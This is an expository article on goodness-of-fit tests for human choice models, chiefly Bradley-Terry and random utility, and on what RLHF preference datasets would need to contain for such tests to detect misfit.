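# Goodness-of-fit testing for human choice models in preference datasets

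## Preference votes, choice models and tests of fit

Goodness-of-fit testing checks whether a set of observations could plausibly have come from a given model. When the observations are choices (which of two recipes a taster liked, which train a commuter took, which of two chatbot answers a rater voted for), the model is a choice model, which gives the probability of each possible choice. Statisticians have had tests for such models since the 1950s. The tests have a new use now that developers train large language models on human votes, usually with a choice model called the Bradley-Terry model, whose assumptions may not hold for those votes.

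A preference dataset is a collection of such votes, each recording which of two or more answers to a prompt a rater chose. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer recommends a polite apology, an explanation and a new deadline, and drafts the message. The other begins "Just say you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. The rater prefers the polite answer, and the dataset records the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer.

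A preference dataset often records only which of two answers a rater preferred. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset* page describes a standardized copy of votes that the AI developer Anthropic collected, with one column for the "chosen" answer and one for the "rejected". Raters sometimes give more detail. Lambert's *Lecture 8* notes that Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale, which recorded how strongly they preferred one answer and didn't allow ties. But Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces the ratings to a winner and a loser before training. The reduced record doesn't show how strong the preference was or whether another rater would have agreed.

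### From votes to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

The link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model. Write s(i) for the score of answer i and p(i,j) for the probability that a rater chooses i over j. Then

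p(i,j) = exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(i)) + exp(s(j))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))].

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing i over j equal the difference between their scores. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give p = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, as do scores of 12 and 11.

To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The quantity they maximize is the log-likelihood, the sum over all votes of log p(winner, loser). If w(i,j) is the number of votes for i over j, the same sum is

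log L = Σ [w(i,j) log p(i,j) + w(j,i) log p(j,i)], taken over all pairs.

In practice, training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, called the loss. A vote for an answer with score 2 over an answer with score 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, and a vote the other way adds 1.31, so training tends to raise the scores of the answers raters chose relative to those they rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. The only new part is that a network computes each score from the text, so votes on one prompt can affect the scores of answers to another. The same work defends the choice model on practical grounds, because it gives a simple loss, and says it should not be taken as a full account of why preferences vary.

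### Where the model came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always give the same verdict. He explained that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. He proposed checking this by comparing the observed proportions of votes with the theoretical ones, to see whether the normal curve leaves smaller discrepancies than other shapes do.

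The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley-Terry formula in 1929, for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from tasting experiments, where the palate tires quickly and people judge best with few samples in front of them. Their version amounts to Thurstone's model with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Both models also make a much stronger assumption, that each option has one fixed score and that people compare scores plus independent noise with the same distribution for every option. We call any model of this kind an independent-noise model.

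In 1959 Duncan Luce also derived the Bradley-Terry formula, as the two-option case of an axiom about choices from larger sets. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Daniel McFadden then applied these ideas to real decisions. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that appeared in print in 1974, set out the statistical method, which transport planners, marketers and political scientists adopted. In economics, the model belongs to the broader family of random utility models, in which each choice follows a ranking drawn at random.

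Language models are the most recent application. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) traces the current practice to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, and to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Long Ouyang and colleagues used to show how much the method could do.

By 2026 the Bradley-Terry model is the default. Raheja and Pochhi compare seven training methods, and four of them rest on it: standard RLHF, SimPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. The other three replace it, for example with a squared margin or a loss that needs only thumbs up or thumbs down. Stanford's textbook on learning from human preferences calls Bradley-Terry the "mathematical backbone" of the field. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and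 colleagues, 2026) also describes its use on public leaderboards, where the options being ranked are whole language models. How widely commercial labs use it is harder to say, since they publish little about their data. Where answers can be checked, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can reward correctness and do without votes.

### What a test of fit does

A test of fit compares a null hypothesis, here that the votes came from a Bradley-Terry model with some set of scores, with a more permissive model. The natural choice is the saturated model, which gives every pair its own probability, regardless of which options the pairs share. For n options, the saturated model has n(n−1)/2 free probabilities, as Fang and colleagues count them, and Bradley-Terry has n−1 free scores. With 100 options that is 4,950 against 99, and the test can check only the restrictions that account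 for this difference.

The saturated model always fits at least as well, since it can copy the observed proportions exactly. The usual test statistic measures how much better it fits, as twice the difference between the two maximized log-likelihoods. If the null hypothesis is true and each pair has plenty of votes, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters in the saturated model. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed, not the probability that the model is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a rejection, so the test rejects a true model about one time in twenty.

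Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, analyzes a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 votes. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4.

| Pair | Votes | Votes for the first | Expected under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 140 | 112 | 115.9 |
| 3 over 1 | 54 | 39 | 36.7 |
| 4 over 1 | 57 | 34 | 32.5 |
| 2 over 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
| 2 over 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |

Five pairs and three free scores leave two degrees of freedom. The statistic is 2.02, with a p-value of about 0.36. Discrepancies at least this large would occur in more than a third of repetitions even if the model were exactly right, and Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, it usually fitted well. When it failed, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed judgments of pairs that included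 such a product.

A test that fails to reject a model does not show that the model is right, because there may be too little data to detect the error. The probability that a test rejects a wrong model is called its power, and it can vary widely with the number of votes. Suppose raters choose answer A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent of the time, and A over C 95 percent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply along the chain, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C only 69 percent of the time. Although this error is large, the usual large-sample approximation implies that the test would reject the model less than a third of the time with 10 votes on each pair, about half the time with 20, and nearly nine times in ten with 50.

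With enough votes, the test will also reject a model that predicts 69 percent where the truth is 70, an error that few people training a reward model would worry about. A p-value should therefore come with an estimate of the size of the misfit.

### Prediction, comparison and fit

People who say that a choice model "works" may mean that it predicts votes it was not fitted to, that it does better than another model, or that it could have generated the data. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

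The taste test shows how beating a rival model differs from fitting the data. Bradley also compared the model with the hypothesis that all four versions are equally good, and the statistic was 103.06 on three degrees of freedom. This is overwhelming evidence that tasters had preferences, but it doesn't show whether four scores can describe those preferences, which is what the statistic of 2.02 tests. Comparison with a more plausible rival may not help either. Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry give nearly the same fitted probabilities, so they usually fit about equally well, and if raters' choices form a cycle, both models are wrong.

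Similarly, a model can predict well and still show signs of poor fit. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had two AI judges, GPT-5 and Prometheus, compare the answers of competing language models on eight kinds of task. They fitted Bradley-Terry to part of the verdicts and measured its loss on the rest, against a baseline that reused each pair's observed win rate. This baseline is the saturated model used as a predictor. On average, Bradley-Terry predicted slightly better in every setting, lowering the loss by 0.001 to 0.007. They also ran three checks of fit and counted the prediction comparison as a fourth. On GPT-5's unfiltered verdicts, two of the eight tasks triggered warnings on at least two of the four checks, and two more tasks triggered one. The researchers had fixed the warning thresholds beforehand and did not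 use p-values, so the warnings are not formal rejections.

A simpler model that is somewhat wrong can predict better than a correct saturated model, at least until more votes are collected, because the saturated model has many more quantities to estimate and each estimate is noisy. The simpler model may be good enough for someone who only needs forecasts on similar data.

A good fit is less reassuring when the data are about to change. McFadden described one case in Access Magazine. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, the official forecast gave it about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team used a choice model and forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But McFadden conceded that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because the model overstated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep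 taking the bus. It would have misled a planner who used it to decide on station parking.

### Why high accuracy does not show good fit

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of votes in which the chosen answer has the higher score. Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the aim is a better language model, not a better classifier of votes. Accuracy is also nearly useless as a test of fit, since it depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much.

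If each pair of answers A, B and C from the earlier example gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks A above B and B above C, so it picks the majority's favourite in every pair. Its accuracy is 71.7 percent, and no model can do better on these votes because the rest went to the less popular answer. But its probabilities are wrong. It gives 70 percent for A over B and for B over C, where the truth is 60, and 85 percent for A over C, where the truth is 95. With 1,000 votes on each pair, the test statistic would be around 200 on one degree of freedom, far above the rejection threshold of 3.84.

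A model can fit the votes much worse without losing any accuracy. If the three answers are given scores of 10, 5 and 0, the ranking is unchanged and accuracy stays at 71.7 percent, but the predicted chance of A beating B becomes 99.3 percent. The average loss per vote is then 1.50, compared with 0.69 from predicting 50 percent for every vote.

The gaps between scores matter because the second step of RLHF uses them. Zeng and colleagues show that, in the standard set-up, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 1, scores that matched the raters' true odds would multiply the model's odds of A over B by 1.5. The best-fitting scores multiply them by about 2.4, and the scores of 10 and 5 by about 148.

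A model can fit the data well and still have low accuracy. If raters split 55 to 45 on every pair, a model with exactly the right probabilities will be 55 percent accurate.

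## What random utility does and does not rule out

Votes that fail a test of the Bradley-Terry model may still come from people with orderly preferences, because a rejection does not show whether the fixed scores, the independent noise or the logistic curve is wrong. Random utility theory makes a much weaker assumption, but some patterns of votes contradict that too. Researchers use "random utility" in two senses, and a statement can be true in only one of them.

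### Two senses of the term

In the broad sense, a random utility model assumes that each choice follows some strict ranking of the options, and that the rankings occur with fixed probabilities. If P(r) is the probability of ranking r, then

p(i,j) = Σ P(r), taken over all rankings r that place i above j.

For larger sets, too, the probability of choosing i is the total probability of the rankings that place i above everything else in the set.

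The rankings can vary because raters differ, or because one rater ranks the same answers differently on different days. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) calls differences between people "preference heterogeneity" and changes within a person "random preferences". Votes pooled without rater identities look the same in both cases.

A random utility model allows any mix of rankings, but no rater can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at the same moment. The mix must also stay the same whichever answers are shown, so adding a third answer cannot change how raters rank the first two.

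In the narrower sense, random utility means the independent-noise model, in which the chooser picks the option with the largest s(i) + ε(i), where s(i) is the option's score and ε(i) is its noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, because the difference between two independent draws from that distribution follows a logistic distribution.

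Every independent-noise model is also a random utility model in the broad sense, since sorting the options by s(i) + ε(i) produces a ranking. The converse is false because the noise terms must be independent, not because utility is a score plus noise. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), which adapts choice models to language model training, also writes utility as a score plus noise but lets the noise terms have any joint distribution. This form can represent every random utility model in the broad sense. To do so, one can set every score to zero, draw a ranking from the model's distribution, and let each option's noise term record its place in that ranking.

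*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox* distinguishes random utility in general from the version with independent and identically distributed noise, which it calls Fechnerian random utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "random utility" even more narrowly, treating the independence of irrelevant alternatives as a consequence of it. This is correct for Bradley-Terry and its extension to larger sets, but not for random utility in general.

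### From loose conditions to strict ones

Suppose raters choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability 0.7, and answer 2 over answer 3 with probability 0.6. How often must they choose answer 1 over answer 3?

Psychologists use three standard conditions, called weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. All three apply when p(i,j) and p(j,k) are both at least one half. The weak condition requires p(i,k) to be at least one half, the moderate condition at least the smaller of p(i,j) and p(j,k), and the strong condition at least the larger. The table compares these conditions with what broad random utility and Bradley-Terry require, for the example and for a more lopsided case.

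| Condition | Required p(1,3) if p(1,2) = 0.7 and p(2,3) = 0.6 | Required p(1,3) if both are 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad random utility | at least 0.3 | at least 0.8 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.6 | at least 0.9 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.7 | at least 0.9 |
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 0.778 | exactly 0.988 |

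Suppose A is chosen over B with probability 0.7, and B over C with probability 0.6. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 2 multiply to 3.5 to 1, so A is chosen over C with probability 0.778. Thurstone's model with independent noise gives 0.782.

Strong stochastic transitivity follows from independent noise of any shape. With such noise, p(i,j) depends only on the gap s(i) − s(j) and never falls as the gap grows. If answer 1 usually beats 2 and 2 usually beats 3, both gaps are zero or more, and the gap between 1 and 3 is their sum. That sum is at least as large as either gap, so p(1,3) is at least as large as both p(1,2) and p(2,3).

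Real comparisons can easily violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose answer 2 is a copy of answer 1 with a typo, and answer 3 takes a different approach that raters like about equally well. Nearly everyone prefers 1 to 2, but the typo hardly matters when raters compare 2 with 3. The probabilities might then be 0.95 for 1 over 2, 0.50 for 2 over 3 and 0.52 for 1 over 3. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last probability to be at least 0.95, while moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that it be at least 0.50.

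The moderate condition suits cases like this one because it allows some comparisons to be noisier than others. If Thurstone's noise terms are normal but may be correlated, then p(i,j) = Φ((s(i) − s(j))/σ(i,j)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ(i,j) is the standard deviation of the difference in noise. Two nearly identical answers have a small σ. Suppose s(1) ≥ s(2) ≥ s(3). Since σ(1,3) cannot exceed σ(1,2) + σ(2,3), the ratio of score gap to σ for 1 against 3 is at least the sum of the other two gaps divided by the sum of their deviations. That quotient is at least the smaller of the two separate ratios, so p(1,3) is at least the smaller of p(1,2) and p(2,3), as moderate stochastic transitivity requires.

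Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the majority preferences be consistent with some ranking of the options. The size of each majority does not matter, so a 51 percent majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

Broad random utility is the loosest condition in the first column of the table, but as the second column shows, weak stochastic transitivity does not imply it. If p(1,2) and p(2,3) are both 0.9 and p(1,3) is 0.7, the majority preferences are transitive, yet no mix of rankings can produce these probabilities. Nor does broad random utility imply weak stochastic transitivity, because some mixes of rankings produce majority preferences that form a cycle.

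Bradley-Terry implies independent noise, which implies strong stochastic transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. When there are no more than five options, moderate stochastic transitivity also implies broad random utility.

### Orderly raters, circular majorities

Suppose a third of raters rank the answers 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, a third rank them 2, 3, 1, and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three groups prefer answer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Each of these majority preferences has probability 2/3, and together they form a cycle, although every rater has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

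One person's choices can also form a cycle when they are added up. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places each time they meet. The adviser chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each in 20 cases out of 30. The student doubts the adviser's rationality. But the adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place nearest to her classroom. Ordering places by distance can't produce a cycle on any given day, so the cycle appears only when the student combines choices from different days.

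A cyclic majority is therefore not evidence against broad random utility, even when there are too many votes for chance to explain it. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that psychologists for decades mistook violations of weak stochastic transitivity for proof that people's preferences were intransitive.

A reward model that gives each answer a single score still cannot represent the cycle, even if every rater is entirely sensible. With equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, when the true split is two to one. No other scores can match all three majorities, because scores rank the answers and no ranking agrees with a cycle.

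The two senses of random utility have caused some confusion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under the paper's definition of these models as latent scores plus independent, identically distributed noise, but not in the broad sense, since the three groups of raters above violate even weak stochastic transitivity.

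Chawla and colleagues asked language models to compare the same pairs many times and found violations of strong stochastic transitivity too large to be sampling noise around one set of scores. This is evidence against independent noise, but not against random utility in general. The model they propose instead is itself a random utility model. In it, each comparison first selects one of several sets of Bradley-Terry scores, and then either uses those scores or flips a coin. Each set of scores with its noise amounts to a distribution over rankings, and the coin flips amount to a distribution in which all rankings are equally likely. A mixture of these distributions is also a distribution over rankings.

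### The triangle inequality

Broad random utility does limit how strong a cycle can be. Any ranking that places 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 must place 1 above 3. If 70 percent of rankings place 1 above 2 and 60 percent place 2 above 3, at least 30 percent must do both, because the two groups add up to 130 percent and have to overlap. In general,

p(1,3) ≥ p(1,2) + p(2,3) − 1.

This is the triangle inequality, and it gives the 0.3 in the table of conditions. Replacing p(1,3) with 1 − p(3,1) puts it in a form that treats the three answers alike:

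p(1,2) + p(2,3) + p(3,1) ≤ 2.

A list of all six rankings shows the reason for the 2. Each column below is one ranking, with the best answer first, and a 1 marks a choice that follows from that ranking.

| Choice | 1,2,3 | 1,3,2 | 2,1,3 | 2,3,1 | 3,1,2 | 3,2,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 over 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 over 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

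No column has three 1s, so no average of the columns can add up to more than 2. A cycle with probability 2/3 on each pair adds up to exactly 2, so it passes. A cycle with 0.9 on each pair adds up to 2.7, so no population of consistent raters could produce it, however varied their tastes. Some of the choices must have come from something other than a stable mix of rankings. For example, raters might judge 1 against 2 on accuracy and 2 against 3 on tone.

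With up to five options, pairwise probabilities are consistent with broad random utility if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues tested these inequalities on 107 sets of human choices pooled across participants and found only four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

For six or more options, the triangle inequalities are necessary but no longer sufficient, and nobody has a manageable list of the other inequalities needed. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) describes such a list as apparently out of reach because a closely related problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method can solve all large cases quickly.

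### Choices from three or more answers

Random utility restricts choices from larger sets as well as votes on pairs. If raters also choose the best of three answers, the same mix of rankings must explain both those choices and the pairwise votes, which adds new ways for the model to fail.

Suppose again that p(1,2) = 0.7 and p(2,3) = 0.6, and that p(1,3) = 0.6. When all three answers are available, raters choose answer 1 half the time and answers 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. Answer 1 therefore gets 70 percent of votes against answer 2 alone, but only 50 percent when answer 3 is also available. The 20-point difference must come from rankings that place 3 first, 1 second and 2 last. Similar subtractions give the probabilities of the other rankings.

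| Ranking, best first | Share in the pair minus share among all three | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 over 3: 0.60 − 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 over 2: 0.40 − 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 over 3: 0.60 − 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 over 1: 0.40 − 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 over 2: 0.70 − 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 over 1: 0.30 − 0.25 | 0.05 |

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, so a mix of rankings explains the choices. If raters instead chose answer 1 from the full set 65 percent of the time, the ranking 2, 1, 3 would need a probability of 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05, which is impossible. Adding answer 2 would have made raters more likely to choose answer 1, perhaps because answer 1 looks good by comparison. We could not detect this effect from the pairwise votes alone.

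These differences are examples of Block-Marschak polynomials. For an option i and a set D that contains it, the polynomial is

BM(i,D) = Σ (−1)^m p(i,E), taken over all sets E that contain D,

where p(i,E) is the probability of choosing i from E, and m is the number of options in E but not in D. If random utility holds, BM(i,D) is the probability that i ranks above everything else in D and below everything outside it. Setting D = {1} in the example gives 1 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2, the probability that answer 1 comes last. This matches the table, where the two rankings with answer 1 at the bottom have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05.

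The polynomials are probabilities under the model, so none of them can be negative. The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak established this around 1960. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts that Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978. If none of the polynomials is negative, some mix of rankings reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. With four or more options there may be several such mixes, so even when the model fits, the choices may not determine which rankings people hold.

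Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities for every possible set of options, which hardly any dataset provides. With n options there are n × 2^(n−1) polynomials to check, or 12 for three options and 5,120 for ten.

Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, that applies whichever choice sets are in the data. It concerns any list of choices, each naming an option and the set it came from, with repetitions allowed. The sum of the choices' probabilities must not exceed the largest number of choices on the list that are consistent with a single ranking. Random utility implies this because the sum is then the average, over rankings, of the number of listed choices consistent with each ranking, and an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

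The triangle inequality is one case. A single ranking can produce at most two of the three choices in the list "1 from {1,2}, 2 from {2,3}, 3 from {1,3}". The impossible example above fails on a shorter list, "1 from {1,2,3}, 3 from {1,3}". A ranking can produce at most one of these two choices, but their probabilities add up to 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05. McFadden and Richter proved that passing every such list is also sufficient for random utility. This condition is difficult to check because there are infinitely many lists, though *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out that many of the resulting inequalities are redundant.

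### Kitamura and Stoye's test

All the conditions so far concern true probabilities, but researchers observe only sample frequencies. Even if random utility holds, these frequencies can violate an inequality by chance. Researchers therefore need to test whether the violation is too large to be explained by chance, preferably without having to list every inequality.

In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2018) start from the rankings instead. Each column of their matrix A describes one choice type, a consistent way of choosing from all the sets in the data. For three answers compared in pairs, A is the table of 0s and 1s above, with three more rows for the opposite choices. Random utility holds if the choice probabilities equal Aν for some list of nonnegative weights ν. All such vectors Aν form a cone, a flat-sided shape that spreads out from the origin.

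The test statistic measures how far the observed frequencies f lie from this cone:

J = N × min (f − Aν)′ Ω (f − Aν), taken over all ν ≥ 0.

N is the number of observations, and Ω is a diagonal matrix that sets the weight of each frequency. If the frequencies lie inside the cone, J is zero and the data give no evidence against the model.

If J is positive, the next step is to find out how large it could be by chance. The usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply. Samples rarely fall outside the cone when the true probabilities lie deep inside it, but often do when they lie on an edge where several sides meet. The right threshold therefore depends on which sides are close to the true probabilities. The researcher doesn't know those probabilities and, in large problems, doesn't know where the sides are either.

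Kitamura and Stoye use a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the observed choices. The simplest version would shift these samples so that they center on the point of the cone nearest to the data. This rejects true models too often, because that point usually touches only some of the sides that matter. They therefore shrink the cone slightly, by requiring every choice type to have at least a small positive weight. The procedure then has four steps:

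1. Find the point in the shrunken cone that is closest to the observed frequencies.
2. Shift the bootstrap samples so that they center on this point.
3. Calculate the distance from each shifted sample to the shrunken cone.
4. Take as the p-value the share of these distances that are at least as large as J.

Shrinking the cone brings nearby sides into contact with the center of the bootstrap samples, so the bootstrap takes them into account. The minimum weight falls toward zero as the data grow, but slowly enough that the bootstrap still accounts for these sides. Kitamura and Stoye prove that in large samples the test rejects true models no more often than its significance level allows.

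Their simulations suggest that the test needs plenty of data. They tried three violations in a problem with three sets of four options. With 100 choices from each set, the test detected the violations 20, 33 and 93 percent of the time, respectively. With 1,000 choices per set, it detected each at least 97 percent of the time.

Kitamura and Stoye designed the test for household spending. A household that could have afforded last year's purchases but bought something else reveals that it prefers what it bought, and a consistent household's revealed preferences never form a cycle. The British survey they used interviews different households each year, so they could not check any one household for cycles. They could instead test whether the yearly spending patterns fit some mix of consistent households.

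The study used 26,341 observations from 1975 to 1999, all from households with a car and at least one child. It divided spending into three, four or five kinds of goods and tested blocks of seven or eight years. The largest matrix had 336,467 columns. In most blocks the estimated frequencies lay outside the cone, but none of the 75 tests was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.13.

Kitamura and Stoye traced many of the small violations to pairs of years with similar budgets. In such a pair, two probabilities that must add up to no more than 1 often have a true sum just below 1, so separate estimates of them can easily add up to more than 1. In one case the estimated sum was 1.006. This explains why small violations were so common, but it also means the data can't strongly support the model.

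In contrast to the earlier result, *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) reports evidence against random utility and in favor of a wider model, using the same survey of British spending. The wider model extends the method to people whose preferences may form cycles. It adds columns to the matrix for types that never contradict themselves between two budgets but may do so across three or more.

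The matrix can also be used for prediction. *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) adds rows for unobserved choices and finds the highest and lowest probabilities consistent with the data. In the running example, knowing that p(1,2) is 0.7 and p(2,3) is 0.6 only limits p(1,3) to between 0.3 and 1. Bradley-Terry gives a single prediction of 0.778 from the same two numbers, but almost all of that precision comes from its assumptions about scores and noise.

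### Computing cost

The matrix grows very quickly with the number of options. Five options have 120 possible rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and thirteen have more than six billion. The bootstrap also requires finding the closest point thousands of times.

*Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018) avoids writing out the whole matrix. The algorithm begins with a few choice types, finds the mix of them closest to the data, and then searches for another type that would bring the mix closer. It stops when no such type exists. The search is hard and takes up most of the running time.

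*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) speeds up the test by representing each ranking as a path through a network. The path starts from the empty set and adds one option at a time, from worst to best, until it reaches the full set. The most useful ranking is then the best path, which a graphics processor can find quickly. This cut the time for one test with 25 options from 57 hours with the best earlier method to about 25 minutes.

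Chang and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so faster methods raise the limit on the number of options but don't remove it. On one graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, their programs handle up to 35 options if most of the data are pairwise comparisons, and up to 24 if the data cover many larger sets. This should be enough for preference votes, since few people will want to compare more than 35 answers to the same prompt.

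### What the test would need from preference votes

Many RLHF preference datasets have two answers per prompt and one vote per pair. The test can't reject random utility on such data, because any probability for a single pair is consistent with some mix of rankings. A rejection requires at least a triangle of comparisons, with votes on answers 1 against 2, 2 against 3, and 1 against 3.

One vote on each pair in the triangle is still not enough, because raters who split evenly on every pair and vote independently produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The number of votes needed per pair depends on the size of the violation. A cycle with a probability of 0.9 on each pair would show up clearly with ten votes per pair. With 0.7 on each pair, the sum exceeds the limit of 2 by only 0.1, and a test would need about 400 votes per pair to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the violation, by the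 usual normal approximation.

The votes on different pairs must also come from the same mix of raters. Suppose three groups of raters have different but consistent preferences, and each group judges only one of the three pairs. Each group could be unanimous, and the votes could form a perfect cycle even though nobody has cyclic preferences. Assigning raters to pairs at random prevents this. Sets of more than two answers are also useful if raters pick a single best answer from sets of different sizes.

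Some developers ask raters to rank several answers and then split each ranking into pairs. If every rater ranks all the answers, these pairs can't test random utility, because their frequencies are a mix of rankings by construction and will always pass.

No one seems to have published an application of Kitamura and Stoye's test to human votes on language-model answers. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds no study that applies the standard consistency checks from consumer theory to language models trained with some of the newer alternatives to Bradley-Terry.

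The nearest example tests choices made by language models themselves. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose from sets of Apple Watches. Each model chose 2,000 times from each of 8,807 sets drawn from 18 watches, including every pair and every triple, with the watches in random order. The test rejected random utility for both models, with p-values that round to 0.000. The distance from the closest mix of rankings was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

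A habit of picking the first watch listed could not have caused these rejections on its own, because when the order is random it amounts to choosing at random, which a mix of all rankings can reproduce. The distances add up discrepancies over thousands of sets, so they don't show how far off a typical probability was. The result also doesn't show whether the models' choices between two watches formed strong cycles, or whether adding watches to a set changed how the models compared the ones already there. Of these two, only the cycles would appear in a dataset of only pairwise votes.

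## What a dataset must contain before a model can be tested

When a prompt has only two answers, Bradley-Terry fits any split of votes perfectly. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first answer, scores of 1 and 0 reproduce the split, and a different gap between the scores would reproduce any other split. Testing whether answers have scores at all, without assuming how scores depend on the text, requires comparisons that form closed loops and enough votes on each pair to estimate its choice probability. Few public preference datasets, if any, have both for answers to the same prompt.

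### Closed loops

In a comparison graph, each answer is a point, and a line joins every two answers that raters compared. Suppose raters compared answer 1 with 2 and answer 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. We can set s(1) to zero, choose s(2) to match the votes on 1 against 2, and then choose s(3) to match the votes on 2 against 3. No votes remain to test these scores against. (No finite gap between scores matches a unanimous vote exactly, but a large enough gap comes arbitrarily close.) The same procedure works on any tree, which is a connected graph without loops.

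If raters also compare 1 with 3, they close the loop, and now the scores can fail. Write L(i,j) for the log-odds of choosing i over j. Under Bradley-Terry this is s(i) − s(j), so around the triangle every score cancels:

L(1,2) + L(2,3) + L(3,1) = 0.

Nothing forces real votes to obey this equation, or the matching one for a longer loop. The number of independent equations is the test's degrees of freedom. If a path of comparisons links every answer to every other,

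degrees of freedom = compared pairs − answers + 1.

In a connected comparison graph, the number of independent cycles is the number of compared pairs minus the number of answers, plus one. Four answers compared in a chain give 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 cycles, a ring of four gives 1, and comparing all six pairs gives 3. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their test statistic is always zero when the graph is a tree, such as the chain, however many votes there are.

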